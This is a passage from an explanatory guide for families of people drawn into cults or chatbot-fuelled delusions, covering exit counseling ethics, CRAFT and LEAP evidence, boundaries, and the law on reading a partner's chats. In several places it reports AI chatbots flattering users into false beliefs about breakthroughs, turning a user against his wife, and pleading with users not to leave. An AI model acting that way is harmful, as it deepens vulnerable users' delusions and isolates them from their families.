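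The conversations usually take three or four days. Members tend to be defensive at first, but if things go well they begin to ask questions and mention doubts they could not raise inside the group. A former member often joins the team and can answer questions about the leader that no relative could. Their good health is also evidence that leaving does not lead to the bad end the group predicts.

In 1993 Rick Larsen, an Australian, hired Szimhart and another counselor, Patrick Ryan, to talk with Helen, his wife of more than 20 years. She had joined a small group called Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission, changed her name to Xanthe, and moved more than 2,000 miles away. The intervention succeeded, and the couple published a book about it, which Kent and Szimhart consider the only firsthand account of every stage.

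Members who leave may spend one to three weeks in a rehabilitation center and then need counseling, work or somewhere to live. ICSA suggests that it may be unethical to intervene if nobody has arranged this support. If the member stays, the family still needs to maintain the relationship. Goldberg ends the family meetings he mediates by advising everyone to keep talking, even if they disagree.

Exit counseling is expensive. Around 2002, counselors typically charged $500 to $750 each per day, and one specialist asked for $5,000. At the typical rates, two counselors who spent two days with the family and four with the member would have cost $6,000 to $9,000 before travel. In 1992, William Alnor and Ronald Enroth, two evangelical critics of cults, complained in the Christian Research Institute Journal that fees above $20,000 per case were not unusual.

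### The practitioners' written standards

Alnor and Enroth also complained that exit counselors had almost no enforceable rules. Four practitioners later tried to supply some in *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants* (Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues, 1996). The standards require a consultant to explain the purpose, procedure and limits of the work before it begins, and to agree with the client on the problem, the goals and the possible consequences. If anyone without legal permission restrains the person or stops them from leaving, the consultant must end the consultation immediately.

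Rick Ross, the deprogrammer whom Jason Scott sued, published a similar list of his own rules in *Abusive Controlling Relationships* (Ross, 1999). They forbid hypnosis, misleading anyone about the specialist's role or the purpose of the work, and billing for preparation before the family has set a date. Ross wrote that legal threats and long lawsuits had led practitioners to abandon force.

These rules don't fully settle whose interests the counselor serves. Under Ross's standards, the family is the client during the preparation, and the group member becomes the primary client when the intervention begins. By then, the family and the counselor have agreed on what is wrong with the member's life without the member's input. A fair counselor would therefore begin by asking whether the member sees a problem, and be prepared to hear about a different one, such as an unhappy marriage. The standards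 are also voluntary. Under Ross's version, a practitioner who sees a colleague break them should first raise it with that colleague and then, if nothing changes, tell others in the field.

### Information or technique

Exit counselors disagree about how much they should try to change a person's mind. David Clark, Carol Giambalvo and their co-authors favored offering information and letting the member draw conclusions. According to the blog post *Inviting versus Effecting Change* (2009), they thought they were inviting change and accused Steven Hassan of effecting it. The argument became heated at professional conferences in 2000 and 2001.

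Hassan joined the Unification Church at 19 and spent 27 months in it, according to Religioscope's *From deprogramming to strategic interaction* (2003). He later became one of the best-known cult counselors and now sells his own method, the Strategic Interactive Approach. He thinks information is not enough. In a book excerpt in the ICSA e-Newsletter (2004), he argues that groups implant phobias about leaving, and that talking to members can be counterproductive until someone has helped them overcome these fears. He also notes that exit counseling assumed the counselor had information that was difficult to obtain. The internet has made such information much easier to find.

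Hassan is probably right that fear can keep people from considering evidence, but a counselor can ask about those fears openly. Technique is hardest to defend when it is meant to get around the person's judgment. In his first book, published in 1988, Hassan suggested giving information indirectly, in the manner of the hypnotist Milton Erickson, so that members would not automatically shut it out. Ross's standards rule out Ericksonian hypnosis by name because some groups use similar methods.

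Information-only counselors can't claim to be neutral either. They choose which documents to show and in what order, and they bring in a former member whose story is likely to be moving. They can still say that the person they counsel sees the documents, knows who brought them, and can ask for time to check them.

### Surprise meetings and hidden steering

Families do not always tell the member what to expect. In a surprise meeting, the family tells the member only shortly before the counselors arrive. In a covert one, a counselor might "casually" meet the member at a party, befriend them, and steer the conversation to the group. Kent and Szimhart count both as voluntary because the member can stop at any time.

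Someone who is free to leave a meeting may still not have agreed to it. A woman who finds her parents, her brother and two strangers in the living room may stay because walking out would hurt her family. Counselors who favor surprise can reply that her group, if it knew in advance, would coach her or keep her away. That concern is serious when she lives in a commune and rarely comes home, but it is a better excuse for surprising her than for lying to her. If the counselors introduce themselves truthfully and offer to come back another day, she can still make a real choice, though a hurried one.

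The covert meeting is much harder to defend, because she doesn't know that her new friend is working for her parents. *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants* defines thought reform partly as coordinated influence without a person's informed consent, and a staged friendship comes close to that definition. Daniel Shaw, a psychotherapist and former group member, does not practice or advise any deception.

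A family can also steer someone without a staged meeting, by planning months of conversations so that leaving eventually feels like the person's own idea. Hassan's method relies partly on "mini-interactions," in which relatives use each text, call and visit to build trust, gather information and raise questions. His guide for clients, Freedom of Mind Resource Center's *Strategic Interaction Approach (SIA)*, suggests that relatives attend the group's lectures to show that they are "open-minded." This is honest if they go because they want to understand, but it is a pretense if they have already decided that the group must be destroyed.

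Patrick Ryan and Joseph Kelly, who were both once involved in Transcendental Meditation, helped write the 1996 standards and call their work cult mediation. *Cult mediation with Patrick Ryan and Joe Kelly* (Evans, 2026) describes how they first ask a family to list 50 good things about the group. Ryan compares this to visiting someone who owns a painting. The owner will not listen to a guest who calls it ugly, but may listen to one who admires the brushwork and then asks why the head is so big.

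The exercise could be respectful or manipulative, depending on how the family uses it. Relatives who look for 50 good things may find that the group gave their daughter friends and a reason to get up, and may decide to worry less. They may also learn to recite compliments to lower her guard. One way to tell the difference is to imagine her finding the list and the counselor's notes. If she would be touched, or at worst a little annoyed, the family has probably been tactful. If the plan depends on her never finding out, it meets the earlier definition of manipulation as hidden influence, at least where it also exploits a weakness such as her loneliness.

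People often reach conclusions by answering someone else's questions, and those conclusions can still be their own. A teacher who knows the answer to a problem does not deceive students by letting them work it out, but the students know they are in a class.

### The BITE model and its critics

Hassan also devised the BITE model, a checklist for judging how far a group controls its members' behavior, information, thoughts and emotions. Its signs include discouraging individuality, using a special vocabulary and instilling fear. The model may appeal to families because it gives them specific signs to look for when their worry is vague. The Freedom of Mind Resource Center, which Hassan founded, holds the registered trademark for the model and offers a course on it.

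The Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne is one of the harshest critics of Hassan's model. He thinks its signs are so broad that they fit many ordinary churches, political movements and companies, so people can use it to label any group they dislike a cult. Hassan tried to validate the model in his 2020 dissertation with an online survey of former members of groups they considered high-control. Introvigne objects that the respondents were volunteers who already believed someone had controlled them, and that the survey had no proper comparison group. He also cites a 1990 federal court decision that excluded expert testimony on coercive persuasion by religious groups because the theory was not well enough established.

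Introvigne has an allegiance too, as the founder and director of CESNUR, a network of scholars who mostly reject the idea of brainwashing. He published his critique in Bitter Winter, a magazine sympathetic to new religions. But his objection to the survey does not depend on his views about religion. To show that the checklist detects harmful control, a researcher would also have to apply it to contented members and to ordinary organizations, and see whether the results differed.

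The model fits chatbots badly because it was meant for groups in which somebody gives orders. A chatbot cannot stop its user from reading a newspaper or phoning his sister. A companion that pleads with users who say goodbye may well meet the criterion for emotional control, but that does not show whether a user is dependent, deluded or just irritated. A family that confiscated the user's phone, screened his friends and made him feel guilty would probably score higher for control than the chatbot.

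### How little is known about results

There is very little evidence on how often exit counseling works. In 2002, Kent and Szimhart wrote that researchers had only the vaguest ideas about what makes an intervention succeed. This was partly because counselors kept their methods secret so that groups could not prepare members for them. Most of what is known still comes from practitioners describing their own cases.

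Hassan's guide claims an excellent record and says that people rarely return to the group after a three-day meeting, but it also says that meaningful statistics are impossible because every situation is unique. Unique cases can still be counted, as doctors do when they track how many patients recover. Hassan could report how many families hired him and how many of their relatives had left a year later. Even that figure would need careful reading, because Freedom of Mind Resource Center's *Help a Loved One* recommends the three-day meeting only if it is very likely to succeed. Relatives who seem unpromising would not have the meeting, so they would not count among its failures.

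As with deprogramming, nobody knows how many members would have left anyway. Ryan estimates that about 90% of people who join alternative belief groups eventually leave by choice, though he does not know whether that takes a month or 50 years. ICSA's *Mediating to Settle Conflicts in Cultic Groups* reports that its author, a mediator, often never learns how a case turned out. Goldberg says members generally like his mediated meetings because he does not appear to judge them, but families rarely consider the meetings successful. The families hope the member will leave the group, even though he warns them not to expect it, and they are often angry afterward.

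The case for trying exit counseling therefore rests less on proof that it works than on how little is lost if an honest conversation fails. More is lost if the failed conversation cost $9,000 or began with a trick.

### Adapting the method to a supposed discovery

The accountant who resigned over a supposed new source of energy still sleeps and can discuss his plans, so his wife can reasonably try a planned conversation.

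She can do most of the preparation herself. She might write down what has changed since he began the project and what he has gained from it, perhaps excitement after 15 dull years of tax returns. Goldberg's questions can help with this. If he has admitted mistakes before, she should try to remember who pointed them out and how. She can listen to him explain his theory instead of studying a church's doctrine. He would probably be glad to explain it, and she will learn more from an hour of listening than from an article about AI psychosis.

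She may not be the best person to lead the conversation, because she can't discuss the invention without also discussing the mortgage. His older brother might be better, or a former colleague whose judgment he trusts. Three or four people are enough, since a larger group would feel like a trial. Anyone who has already called him crazy should not take part. In *5 Phrases That Push Cult Members Deeper In* (2025), Hassan recalls that when he was in a cult, his sister told him he had been brainwashed, which made her seem like the enemy his leaders had warned him about.

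A former user could do part of what a former group member does. No one else has believed in the accountant's device, but others have believed that a chatbot helped them make a historic discovery, and some are willing to talk about it. The family might find one through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The right person has recovered and can describe how it felt to be certain, how the chatbot answered their doubts, and what they did the day after they gave up. They should not tell the accountant that his case must be the same, because they have not seen his device and former users, like former cult members, can be too quick to recognize their own story in someone else's.

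The invitation should tell him who is coming, what they want to discuss, how long it will take and whether anyone is being paid. His wife might say, "I'm frightened about money, and I'm not convinced the device works. Would you spend Saturday afternoon with me, your brother and an engineer, and show us?" She should add that a man who once went through something similar has offered to come, and that her husband can say no to any of them. A surprise is hard to justify when he lives at home, where nobody can hide him and she can ask again next week.

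He may ask the chatbot whether to accept the invitation. It could warn him against skeptics, but it could equally advise him to go, and an honest invitation gives it less to flag as suspicious. If he brings its arguments to the meeting, his brother can discuss them with him one at a time.

Several days of conversation would probably be too much for the accountant. His project is a few months old and includes a claim that someone can test, while a group member may have years of doctrine and friendships to think through. Two or three hours, followed by the test and another talk a week later, would give him time to think. Kelly considers it hubris to expect anyone to abandon a long-held belief in three days. After leaving his own group, he needed several years before he could think independently about it.

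Everyone should know beforehand what would end the meeting. It stops if he asks to stop, and nobody should follow him to the garage. It should also stop if the relatives start shouting, or if he begins to talk about suicide or enemies, in which case they need urgent help and should leave the physics for later. His wife should also be willing to end the meeting if he agrees to a test, a spending limit and a date for looking for work, because that gives her most of what she needs without making him admit he was foolish.

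### Checking the claim

An engineer can test whether the accountant's device produces more energy than it uses, whereas a religious group's central claims are often impossible to test. The family and the accountant can agree in advance on who will measure the energy going in and out, and on what result would count as failure. He should help choose the engineer, because he will find it easier to dismiss one his wife picked. In the Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult*, Suzanne Newcombe, a scholar of religion, advises asking people about a problem before they meet it, for instance how much money it would be reasonable to spend on the group. The accountant may name a sensible limit if asked today, but a higher one if asked after he has spent that much.

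A second chatbot can be a useful first check because it has not spent months encouraging the person's belief. The Ontario man with the mathematical formula told reporters that he stopped believing in it after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. This is only one case, and a person who seeks a second opinion already has some doubt. Someone with a fixed delusion might not ask, or might decide that Google was hiding the truth.

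The second model can also flatter him. If he pastes in the first chatbot's glowing summary and says he has made a breakthrough, he invites more praise. He and his brother could instead open a new conversation with memory turned off, describe the idea as a stranger's, and ask for the most serious error in it. They should do this together, since a secret test would look like a trap. A model may well find the mistake in his equations, but it cannot measure what the device on his workbench produces, so they still need the engineer even if it finds no error in the theory.

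Szimhart's account of a 1991 case, among the papers introduced by Lennon, shows what a knowledgeable person can achieve and what problems may remain afterward. A 22-year-old woman he calls Connie had come home from a festival in a psychotic state, believing that a spirit named Lily lived in her. She had a shelf of New Age books but no group or leader, so in that respect she was more like someone with a private theory than a cult member. She refused to see a psychiatrist. Szimhart spent the first day drawing her portrait and criticized nothing. On the second day, he noticed that she called Lily "she" and showed her the passage in her favorite author's memoir where Lily is male. Connie was shaken and began to wonder whether she had been deceiving herself. He reports that the Lily identity was gone by that evening.

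During the intervention he stood up and raised his voice, which might have driven someone else out of the room. She was also unwell. At a rehabilitation center, some former cult members prayed over her to drive out demons, and she relapsed. She then agreed to see a psychiatrist, who diagnosed bipolar disorder and prescribed lithium. A year later she was doing well and still taking medication.

The accountant's wife should keep watching his sleep and mood even if the engineer persuades him, because he will have lost a job and a great hope in the same year and may be ashamed to face the people who were right. She can help him write to his old employer and let him decide what to tell the neighbors. If the device fails and he still believes in it, she can hold him to the date for finding work and invite the engineer back if he changes the design. If he decides that the engineer was bribed, he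 needs a doctor more than he needs more argument.

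## What families can say and do at home

The accountant's family could plan a Saturday meeting because he was willing to come. Many families can't arrange one because the person thinks nothing is wrong, so they have to talk at breakfast, on the drive to work or in the hour before bed. There is no handbook for these conversations, according to 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*. The best-tested advice comes from work with families of people who drink or take drugs, because those families have faced the same difficulty for much longer.

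### Three methods from addiction

In the 1960s Vernon Johnson, an Episcopal priest in recovery from alcoholism, decided that people with an addiction could not see it clearly until others confronted them at a moment of crisis. In a Johnson intervention, relatives, friends and colleagues prepare, then tell the drinker as a group what the drinking has done and press them to accept treatment. Like exit counseling, it takes planning, but the group usually arrives with an ultimatum.

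Al-Anon takes nearly the opposite view. In its groups, which are modeled on Alcoholics Anonymous, drinkers' relatives and friends accept that they can't control the drinking and concentrate on their own lives. Getting the drinker into treatment is often not a goal.

Community Reinforcement and Family Training, or CRAFT, teaches a drinker's relatives to influence him without confrontation. Robert Meyers and colleagues developed it in the 1980s from the behaviorist idea that people repeat what brings them rewards. A therapist sees the relative alone, usually for about 12 sessions. They discuss the risk of violence early, because a drinker may react badly when the household changes. The relative then works out what sets off the drinking and what the drinker gets from it. She learns to make sober time more pleasant and to let natural consequences stand, for instance by no longer phoning his boss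 with an excuse. She also learns to pick a good moment to suggest treatment, such as the morning after a bad scare, when he may be more willing to accept.

Meyers, Roozen and Smith (2011), in *The Community Reinforcement Approach*, give the example of a husband who likes his wife to watch television with him after dinner, by which time he has usually been drinking. She tells him at breakfast that she enjoys those evenings but will join him only when he is sober. If he starts to drink, she politely leaves the room. In CRAFT, relatives also set goals for their own lives. A mother who has put off finishing her degree because of her daughter's drug use might take one course and ask a neighbor to stop by on class nights.

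In 1999, William Miller and colleagues published a randomized trial of the three methods with 130 relatives and friends of drinkers who were refusing treatment. *Introducing CRAFT* (Jordan, 2019) reports that 64% of the drinkers entered treatment in the CRAFT group, 30% in the Johnson group and 13% in the Al-Anon group. The Johnson method probably did badly because only about 30% of families go through with the confrontation. When they do, more than 85% of drinkers enter treatment. The comparison is a little unfair to Al-Anon, which wasn't trying to get anyone into treatment. The relatives' well-being improved about equally in all three groups.

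Kirby, Benishek and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Components of Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)*, tested whether relatives needed the whole program. They assigned 115 people to full CRAFT, to four to six sessions only on getting someone into treatment, or to counseling based on Al-Anon and its sister organization for drug users' families. The drug users entered treatment in 62%, 63% and 37% of cases, respectively. The short course did as well as the full program, which is useful for families with little time. But the relatives reported no difference between the groups in drug use, which fell in all three.

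Meyers helped write that paper, so results from other teams are useful. In *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022) tried CRAFT with 249 relatives at 18 ordinary Danish alcohol clinics. After three months, 29% of those who had attended sessions said the drinker had entered treatment, compared with 15% of those who got only a book. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 60% of the relatives answered the follow-up questions. Of all the families that joined, about 15% are known to have gotten the drinker into treatment.

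### Why gamblers may be a better guide than drinkers

*Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry*, a 2020 review by Archer, Harwood and colleagues, covered 14 studies of CRAFT and found it twice as effective as the alternatives at getting people into treatment. The review counted anyone who attended at least one session as having entered treatment, even if they never returned. It rated 12 of the 14 studies as weak.

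The figures for gambling were much lower. In five groups of gamblers' relatives, only 12.5% to 23% of the gamblers entered treatment, and CRAFT did no better than the comparison conditions. Archer and colleagues suggest several reasons. A wife can smell alcohol but may not know whether her husband has placed a bet, so she can't reliably reward him for abstaining. Most of the families had only a workbook, and in the only group that met with therapists, the therapists had six hours of CRAFT training. None of the programs was linked to a treatment service for the gambler.

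Most of this applies to chatbots. A husband can talk to a companion chatbot on the bus or in the bathroom without leaving any trace his wife would notice. Few clinics offer treatment for chatbot use, and a worried relative is more likely to find a web page than a trained therapist. A family that tries CRAFT should expect something closer to the gambling figures than to 64%. But the gambling figures come from a single Canadian research team and small groups, and nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to gambling itself and how much to the workbooks. Families might do better with good therapists and somewhere to send the person for treatment.

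Researchers in Japan have adapted CRAFT for problems that look more like chatbot absorption, but the results so far are discouraging. In *Videoconference-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Parents of Adolescents With Internet Addiction*, Horita, Seki and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 13 parents to 12 weekly video sessions or a waiting list. The teenagers, whose addictions could include gaming, improved slightly more when their parents had the sessions. But the researchers could analyze only nine families, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

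Kubo, Urata and colleagues (2023) studied 29 parents of recluses in *3-day intervention program for family members of hikikomori sufferers*. The children were about 35 on average and had been withdrawn for roughly a decade or more. The program combined CRAFT with mental health first aid. Six months later, parents who had taken it reported that their children were more aggressive than before and that they themselves felt more irritation and anger. The number of children avoiding conversation with the family rose from four of 12 to seven, while in the comparison group it fell from four of 13 to two. Two of the 12 had started work or begun using a support service, compared with one of the 13 in the comparison group.

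The pandemic ended this trial at about a third of its planned size, so it can't show that the program did harm. Kubo and colleagues suspect that some parents were so eager to try what they had just learned that they approached their children too hastily. Families who have just read a guide to AI psychosis could do the same.

### Rewarding time away from the chatbot

A wife whose husband talks to a chatbot all evening could start by working out when he opens it and what he gets from it. If he turns to it after dinner because nobody else asks about his day, asking him herself may do more good than a rule about phones. She could also suggest a walk at the hour when he usually begins. Michelle West, a psychologist interviewed for Hastings (2025), *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, similarly recommends showing people with psychosis plenty of affection and helping them return to hobbies and time outdoors.

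Taking company away is riskier with a chatbot than with alcohol. When the wife in the television example leaves the room, her husband is left with a drink. If he were using a companion chatbot instead, he could tell it his side of the story and get a sympathetic reply. If he uses the chatbot because he is lonely, her absence gives him another reason to use it. She would do better to spend more good time with him than to withdraw her company.

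Letting someone face the consequences of a false belief can help them question it. Allan Brooks, an Ontario man who thought he had invented a mathematical formula, contacted government authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them about security threats his chatbot claimed to have found. According to Michigan Public, he began to have doubts when nobody replied, and only after that took the claims to a second chatbot. If a friend had humored him with a fake official reply, he wouldn't have had that evidence. But someone with a fixed delusion may take the same silence as proof of a cover-up. And a family can't let every consequence stand, because some, such as losing the house, would also hurt the children.

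CRAFT has its own ethical problem. Meyers and colleagues say that a relative may sometimes decide not to tell the drinker about the plan. The wife who explains her rule at breakfast is pressuring her husband openly, and he can argue with her. If she says nothing and becomes warmer or cooler depending on how he behaves, she is training him without his knowledge. She doesn't need to announce every kindness, but if he asks what she is doing, she should be willing to tell him the truth.

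### Asking before arguing

A man 404 Media calls David offered to look at some code that his friend Michael had written with ChatGPT. None of it worked. Michael then sent him thousands of pages of chats and said he had found a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics. David felt as if he were talking to a member of a cult, but he asked how Michael knew that ChatGPT wasn't lying. This was a good question because it lets the person explain and gives them room to notice a weak point themselves.

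Arguing first usually ends the conversation. Emily Hemendinger, a clinical social worker, told Hastings that a belief may serve a function for the person who holds it, and that telling them to snap out of it will only push them further away. An outsider who wants to understand that function will have to ask what the person would miss if the belief turned out to be false.

Pretending to agree is no better, because it gives the person a second flatterer and the outsider will eventually have to admit to having lied. An outsider can accept the feeling without accepting the claim. "That must be frightening" is a fair response whether or not anyone is watching the house. Mocking people mostly makes them keep quiet about their beliefs, and then the family loses its best source of information.

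When an outsider raises a concern, describing specific events works better than labeling the person. James, a man in upstate New York who spoke to Michigan Public, spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. If he had been married, his wife could have said, "You spent $900 last week and we're behind on the gas bill." He could have checked that against the bank account, whereas "You're obsessed" would have started an argument about the word.

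James's friends knew only that he was excited about an AI project. He began to doubt his mission when he read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognized his own story in it. He texted the article to his friends, and they each replied with sympathy. He still had friends to tell, even though they hadn't argued him out of his belief, and none of them held his mistake against him. Keeping in touch can matter more than winning an argument, so some visits and phone calls should have nothing to do with the chatbot.

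### The LEAP method

LEAP stands for Listen, Empathize, Agree and Partner. The psychologist Xavier Amador developed it for people whose relatives are mentally ill and don't recognize it. The outsider first listens to the person and repeats back what they said without correcting it, then acknowledges the emotions behind it. Agreeing means finding something both accept, such as that the person is exhausted, without endorsing a delusion. The two then become partners in a shared goal, such as getting a full night's sleep, even if the person wants it for a secret mission they believe they have.

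Amador advises relatives to wait until the person asks for their opinion of the belief, then give it modestly and agree to disagree. This is tactful, and it stays honest as long as the relative answers when asked. A sister who dodges the question for months lets her brother think she believes him.

The evidence that LEAP works for families is weak. In *Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness*, Tsisar, Zentner and colleagues (2026) taught it with other skills over nine weekly classes and followed 13 carers for two years. The carers liked the classes, and their burden seemed lighter after six months, but there was no significant overall change. The study had no control group, and it measured how the carers were doing, not whether their children became more willing to accept help. *Motivational Interviewing for Loved Ones in Early Psychosis* describes a similar four-session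 course for 31 caregivers. Nearly all of them completed at least three sessions and 84% would definitely recommend it, but the trial was designed to test whether such training was practical. Listening has little downside, though, and a relative who tries it will at least learn more about what the person believes.

### Criticism and relapse

There is better evidence for using a gentle tone. In the 1950s, a British team that included the sociologist George Brown began studying people with schizophrenia after they left the hospital, to learn whether those who went home to a spouse or parents would stay healthier. *Measuring emotions* reports that these patients relapsed more often than those who lived independently.

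Researchers came to explain this by "expressed emotion", meaning criticism, hostility and emotional overinvolvement by relatives. *Caregiving processes and expressed emotion in psychosis, a cross-cultural, meta-analytic review* (O'Driscoll, Sener and colleagues, 2019) pooled 34 studies with 1,982 patients. Patients whose families showed high expressed emotion were about twice as likely to relapse, according to a summary in *Technical commentary family relationships* by NeuRA, an Australian research institute. The studies measured expressed emotion by interviewing relatives, so they recorded how relatives talked about the patient rather than what anyone said at home.

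*Predictors of criticism and emotional over-involvement in relatives of early psychosis patients* studied 91 patients and their relatives. Relatives who were more anxious, or who blamed the patient, were more critical even after the researchers accounted for how ill the patient was. This doesn't prove that criticism causes relapse, but it suggests that criticism depends partly on the relative's own state of mind, which the relative can do something about. *Schizophrenia in a member of the family* adds that highly critical families tend to think the patient could control the symptoms, a mistake that is also easy to make about someone who keeps picking up a phone.

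The link between family criticism and relapse may not hold for every illness. *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder*, a review of seven studies, found that critical comments were more closely tied to relapses into depression than into mania, so a husband who never says a harsh word may still see his wife become manic. Nearly all of this research concerns people with a diagnosed illness, so it offers little evidence about a healthy woman who is fond of her AI companion. Relatives can still raise real problems, such as unpaid rent, without contempt.

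### One conversation, two ways

Suppose a man believes his AI companion is conscious and suffers when he leaves it alone at night. His wife finds him in the kitchen at four in the morning.

In the poor version, she says, "You're up with that thing again. It's a computer program. You sound insane." He says she has never respected anything he cares about. She tells him the company only wants his money and that his brother agrees. He answers that his companion warned him she would react like this. "Then marry it," she says, and he takes the laptop out to the garage.

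Some of what she said may be true, but she began with a verdict and then brought in his absent brother, which left him outnumbered. She also confirmed what the companion had apparently told him about her. She went back to bed without learning what he was afraid of or when he had last slept properly.

In the better version, she asks him to come to bed and saves the rest for Saturday, when he has slept. "You were up until four on Tuesday and Thursday," she says, "and you missed work both times. I'm worried about you. What happens on those nights?" He says his companion is frightened of being alone. "That sounds exhausting," she says. "What do you think would happen if you went to bed?" He isn't sure, and asks whether she thinks he's crazy. "I don't believe she can suffer, though I know you do," she says. "I think you're worn out." He admits that he is, and she asks whether he would try going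 to bed at midnight for three nights. He says he will try two.

She told him what she thinks only after he asked, and she didn't make him give up his belief before he could rest. She shouldn't expect too much of the two nights, because some companions send pleading messages when users leave, and his may tell him on Monday that it was miserable without him. A real husband may also be harder to persuade than this invented one, and if he refuses, she can ask again next week. But if he says that he and his companion should die together, or if he has stopped sleeping altogether, he needs urgent help and she shouldn't wait.

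### Help for the outsider

Etienne Brisson was a 25-year-old business coach from Quebec when a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in a hospital under a court order. He found almost no help for families, and the stories he gathered on Reddit grew into the Human Line Project. Its support group started as a chat among four people and now has around 200 members, who meet on the messaging platform Discord and in weekly calls. Some members have recovered or are trying to recover from delusions, and others are relatives and friends. The moderators make clear that the group does not provide therapy.

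Dupré recounts in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that people in crisis used to join the group and post long messages about their discoveries, often written by a chatbot, so moderators now speak to each applicant by video first. New members write an introduction and read those of others, and many are startled to find that a chatbot told someone else nearly the same thing. Relatives have a separate channel, because reading a recent believer's fond memories of a bot can be painful for a man whose wife has left him.

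The main benefit for relatives seems to be company. One mother sat at the top of the stairs while her son screamed in the basement, and texted with a moderator known as Dex. A woman called Marie, whose mother has become close to a chatbot, likes not having to wonder whether her husband is tired of hearing about it. Dex joined after his wife began communicating with what she took to be spirits inside ChatGPT, and the two are now divorcing. He has learned from former believers how important and closely listened to they felt, which made him wonder whether he had failed to give his wife that.

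Moderators say they have pulled several people back from the edge of a breakdown, but neither Dupré nor Michigan Public reports how many members recover or how they compare with people who never join. Brisson and Brooks, who is also a moderator, say the group is most successful with people who have already begun to doubt. Some of those people would probably have recovered anyway. Brisson and Brooks also find scientific delusions easier to dispel than spiritual ones. Brooks gets about as many emails from people who insist they were right all along as from people who want to get out.

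A relative who only wants support doesn't need proof that the group can cure anyone. But what relatives say there can affect the person they are talking about, and the group puts willing members in touch with journalists and researchers. A wife who tells her story also reveals things about her husband, and if he recovers, he may not want 200 strangers to have read his chats. She can describe what she is going through without giving his name, his employer or passages from those chats.

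### Boundaries and threats

A boundary is a statement of what the speaker will do to protect something of their own. A wife may say she is going to sleep in the spare room because her husband's typing keeps her awake. A brother may refuse to lend more money for an invention, and a daughter may decline to say good night to her father's chatbot companion as if it were her stepmother. They are not telling the absorbed person what to believe or whom to talk to in private, so they do not have to show that the person is ill.

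The same words can be a boundary or a threat. When a woman tells her partner, "I'm taking the children to my mother's," she is setting a boundary if he has been shouting at the walls all night and the children are frightened. She is making a threat if he has only been texting quietly in the next room and she hopes that missing them will make him delete the app. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether she would still go if she knew it would not change his behavior. If the only point of leaving is to hurt him enough that he gives in, she needs the stronger justification that any pressure on an adult requires.

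There are arguments for being firm. Recovery Research Institute's *Does an intervention for concerned significant others increase treatment seeking* describes how people in a Johnson intervention use their relationships as leverage, which gets most drinkers into treatment when the family goes ahead with it. In one CRAFT study that Archer and colleagues cite, 83% of parents got their adult children into treatment, compared with 31% of other relatives and friends. The researchers speculated that parents may have been more willing to distance themselves and less afraid of violence, which would fit the idea that some assertiveness helps.

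Ultimatums are less suited to chatbot use than to drinking. A drinker's family can demand something definite, such as that he enter a clinic with a bed ready that afternoon. A companion user's family can often demand only that he stop, and he can appear to comply while using the chatbot in secret. If he believes that people are plotting against him, he may see relatives who gather to set conditions as part of the plot. If he is suicidal, hearing that his wife will leave could put him in more danger, so she should get him urgent help before she discusses the marriage. And if she makes a threat but doesn't carry it out, he will have less reason to take the next one seriously.

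A fair boundary is specific and restricts no more than it needs to. A wife might say, "I won't talk about the project after ten, because I have to be up at six," which is easy to understand and to keep. She should explain the boundary when both of them are calm and say when she will reconsider it. She can also offer something alongside it, perhaps half an hour of her full attention after dinner.

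Some people will set every reasonable boundary and still find the situation unbearable. They are free to leave, even if the other person is ill, though they should tell someone who can check on that person. Anyone afraid of being hurt can skip the calm explanation and go somewhere safe first.

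## Reading the chats or cutting off access without consent

A wife whose husband refuses to talk about his chatbot may still know the passcode to his phone. She could read his conversations without his knowledge, install software that copies them to her, or delete the account. Frightened relatives can do any of these things in minutes, without consulting a doctor, a judge or anyone else who might tell them to wait.

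### Reading and monitoring

Reading the chats can show relatives what the chatbot has been saying, which those in the Human Line Project reports seldom seemed to know. A wife might learn that her husband plans to kill himself, or that a chatbot has advised him to stop taking a medication. She might also learn nothing, because a heavy user can produce thousands of pages and only a few lines may matter. If she doesn't know how he uses the chatbot, she could mistake a story he is writing for something he believes.

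People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. A woman who reads her partner's chats may come across his sexual fantasies, his complaints about her, or something a friend told him in confidence, and she can't forget it. If he finds out, he can switch to another chatbot or to a mode that saves no history, and she will know less than before.

Monitoring software invades his privacy more because it keeps collecting data. It may copy his bank details, his messages to his doctor, and messages from friends who never agreed to it. She can uninstall the program, but the company that sells it may keep the copies.

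Marriage doesn't give anyone a general right to open a spouse's account. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization, and the Stored Communications Act protects messages held by online services. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes knowingly unauthorised access an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Owning a laptop doesn't necessarily give someone the right to open another person's account on it. A husband who gave his wife his passcode so that she could change the music in the car didn't clearly give her permission to read his chats.

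Couples who share a login are in a different position because both partners are allowed to use the account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to see information don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by looking at it for a bad reason. It is less clear what applies when one partner leaves a family tablet logged in, and this may depend on what the couple normally allowed.

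Monitoring software is riskier because it may count as wiretapping. In *O'Brien v. O'Brien* (2005), a Florida wife secretly installed a program that took pictures of her husband's screen, including his online chats with another woman. An appeals court held that she had illegally intercepted the chats and upheld a decision to exclude them from the divorce case. In England and Wales, repeated monitoring can also be part of the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour. Relatives have a defence if they believed they were acting in the person's best interests and behaved reasonably, but not if their behaviour made the person fear violence. None of these laws was written with AI companions in mind, so anyone planning to do more than glance at the chats should ask a lawyer first.

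### Changing the chatbot or posing as the user

Many chatbots store facts about their users and let them write standing instructions. A sister could delete the entry that says her brother has solved physics and add an instruction to challenge his theory, which might get him more critical answers. Clearing the memory may do little about a user's attachment to the chatbot, though, since memory made almost no difference to most outcomes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

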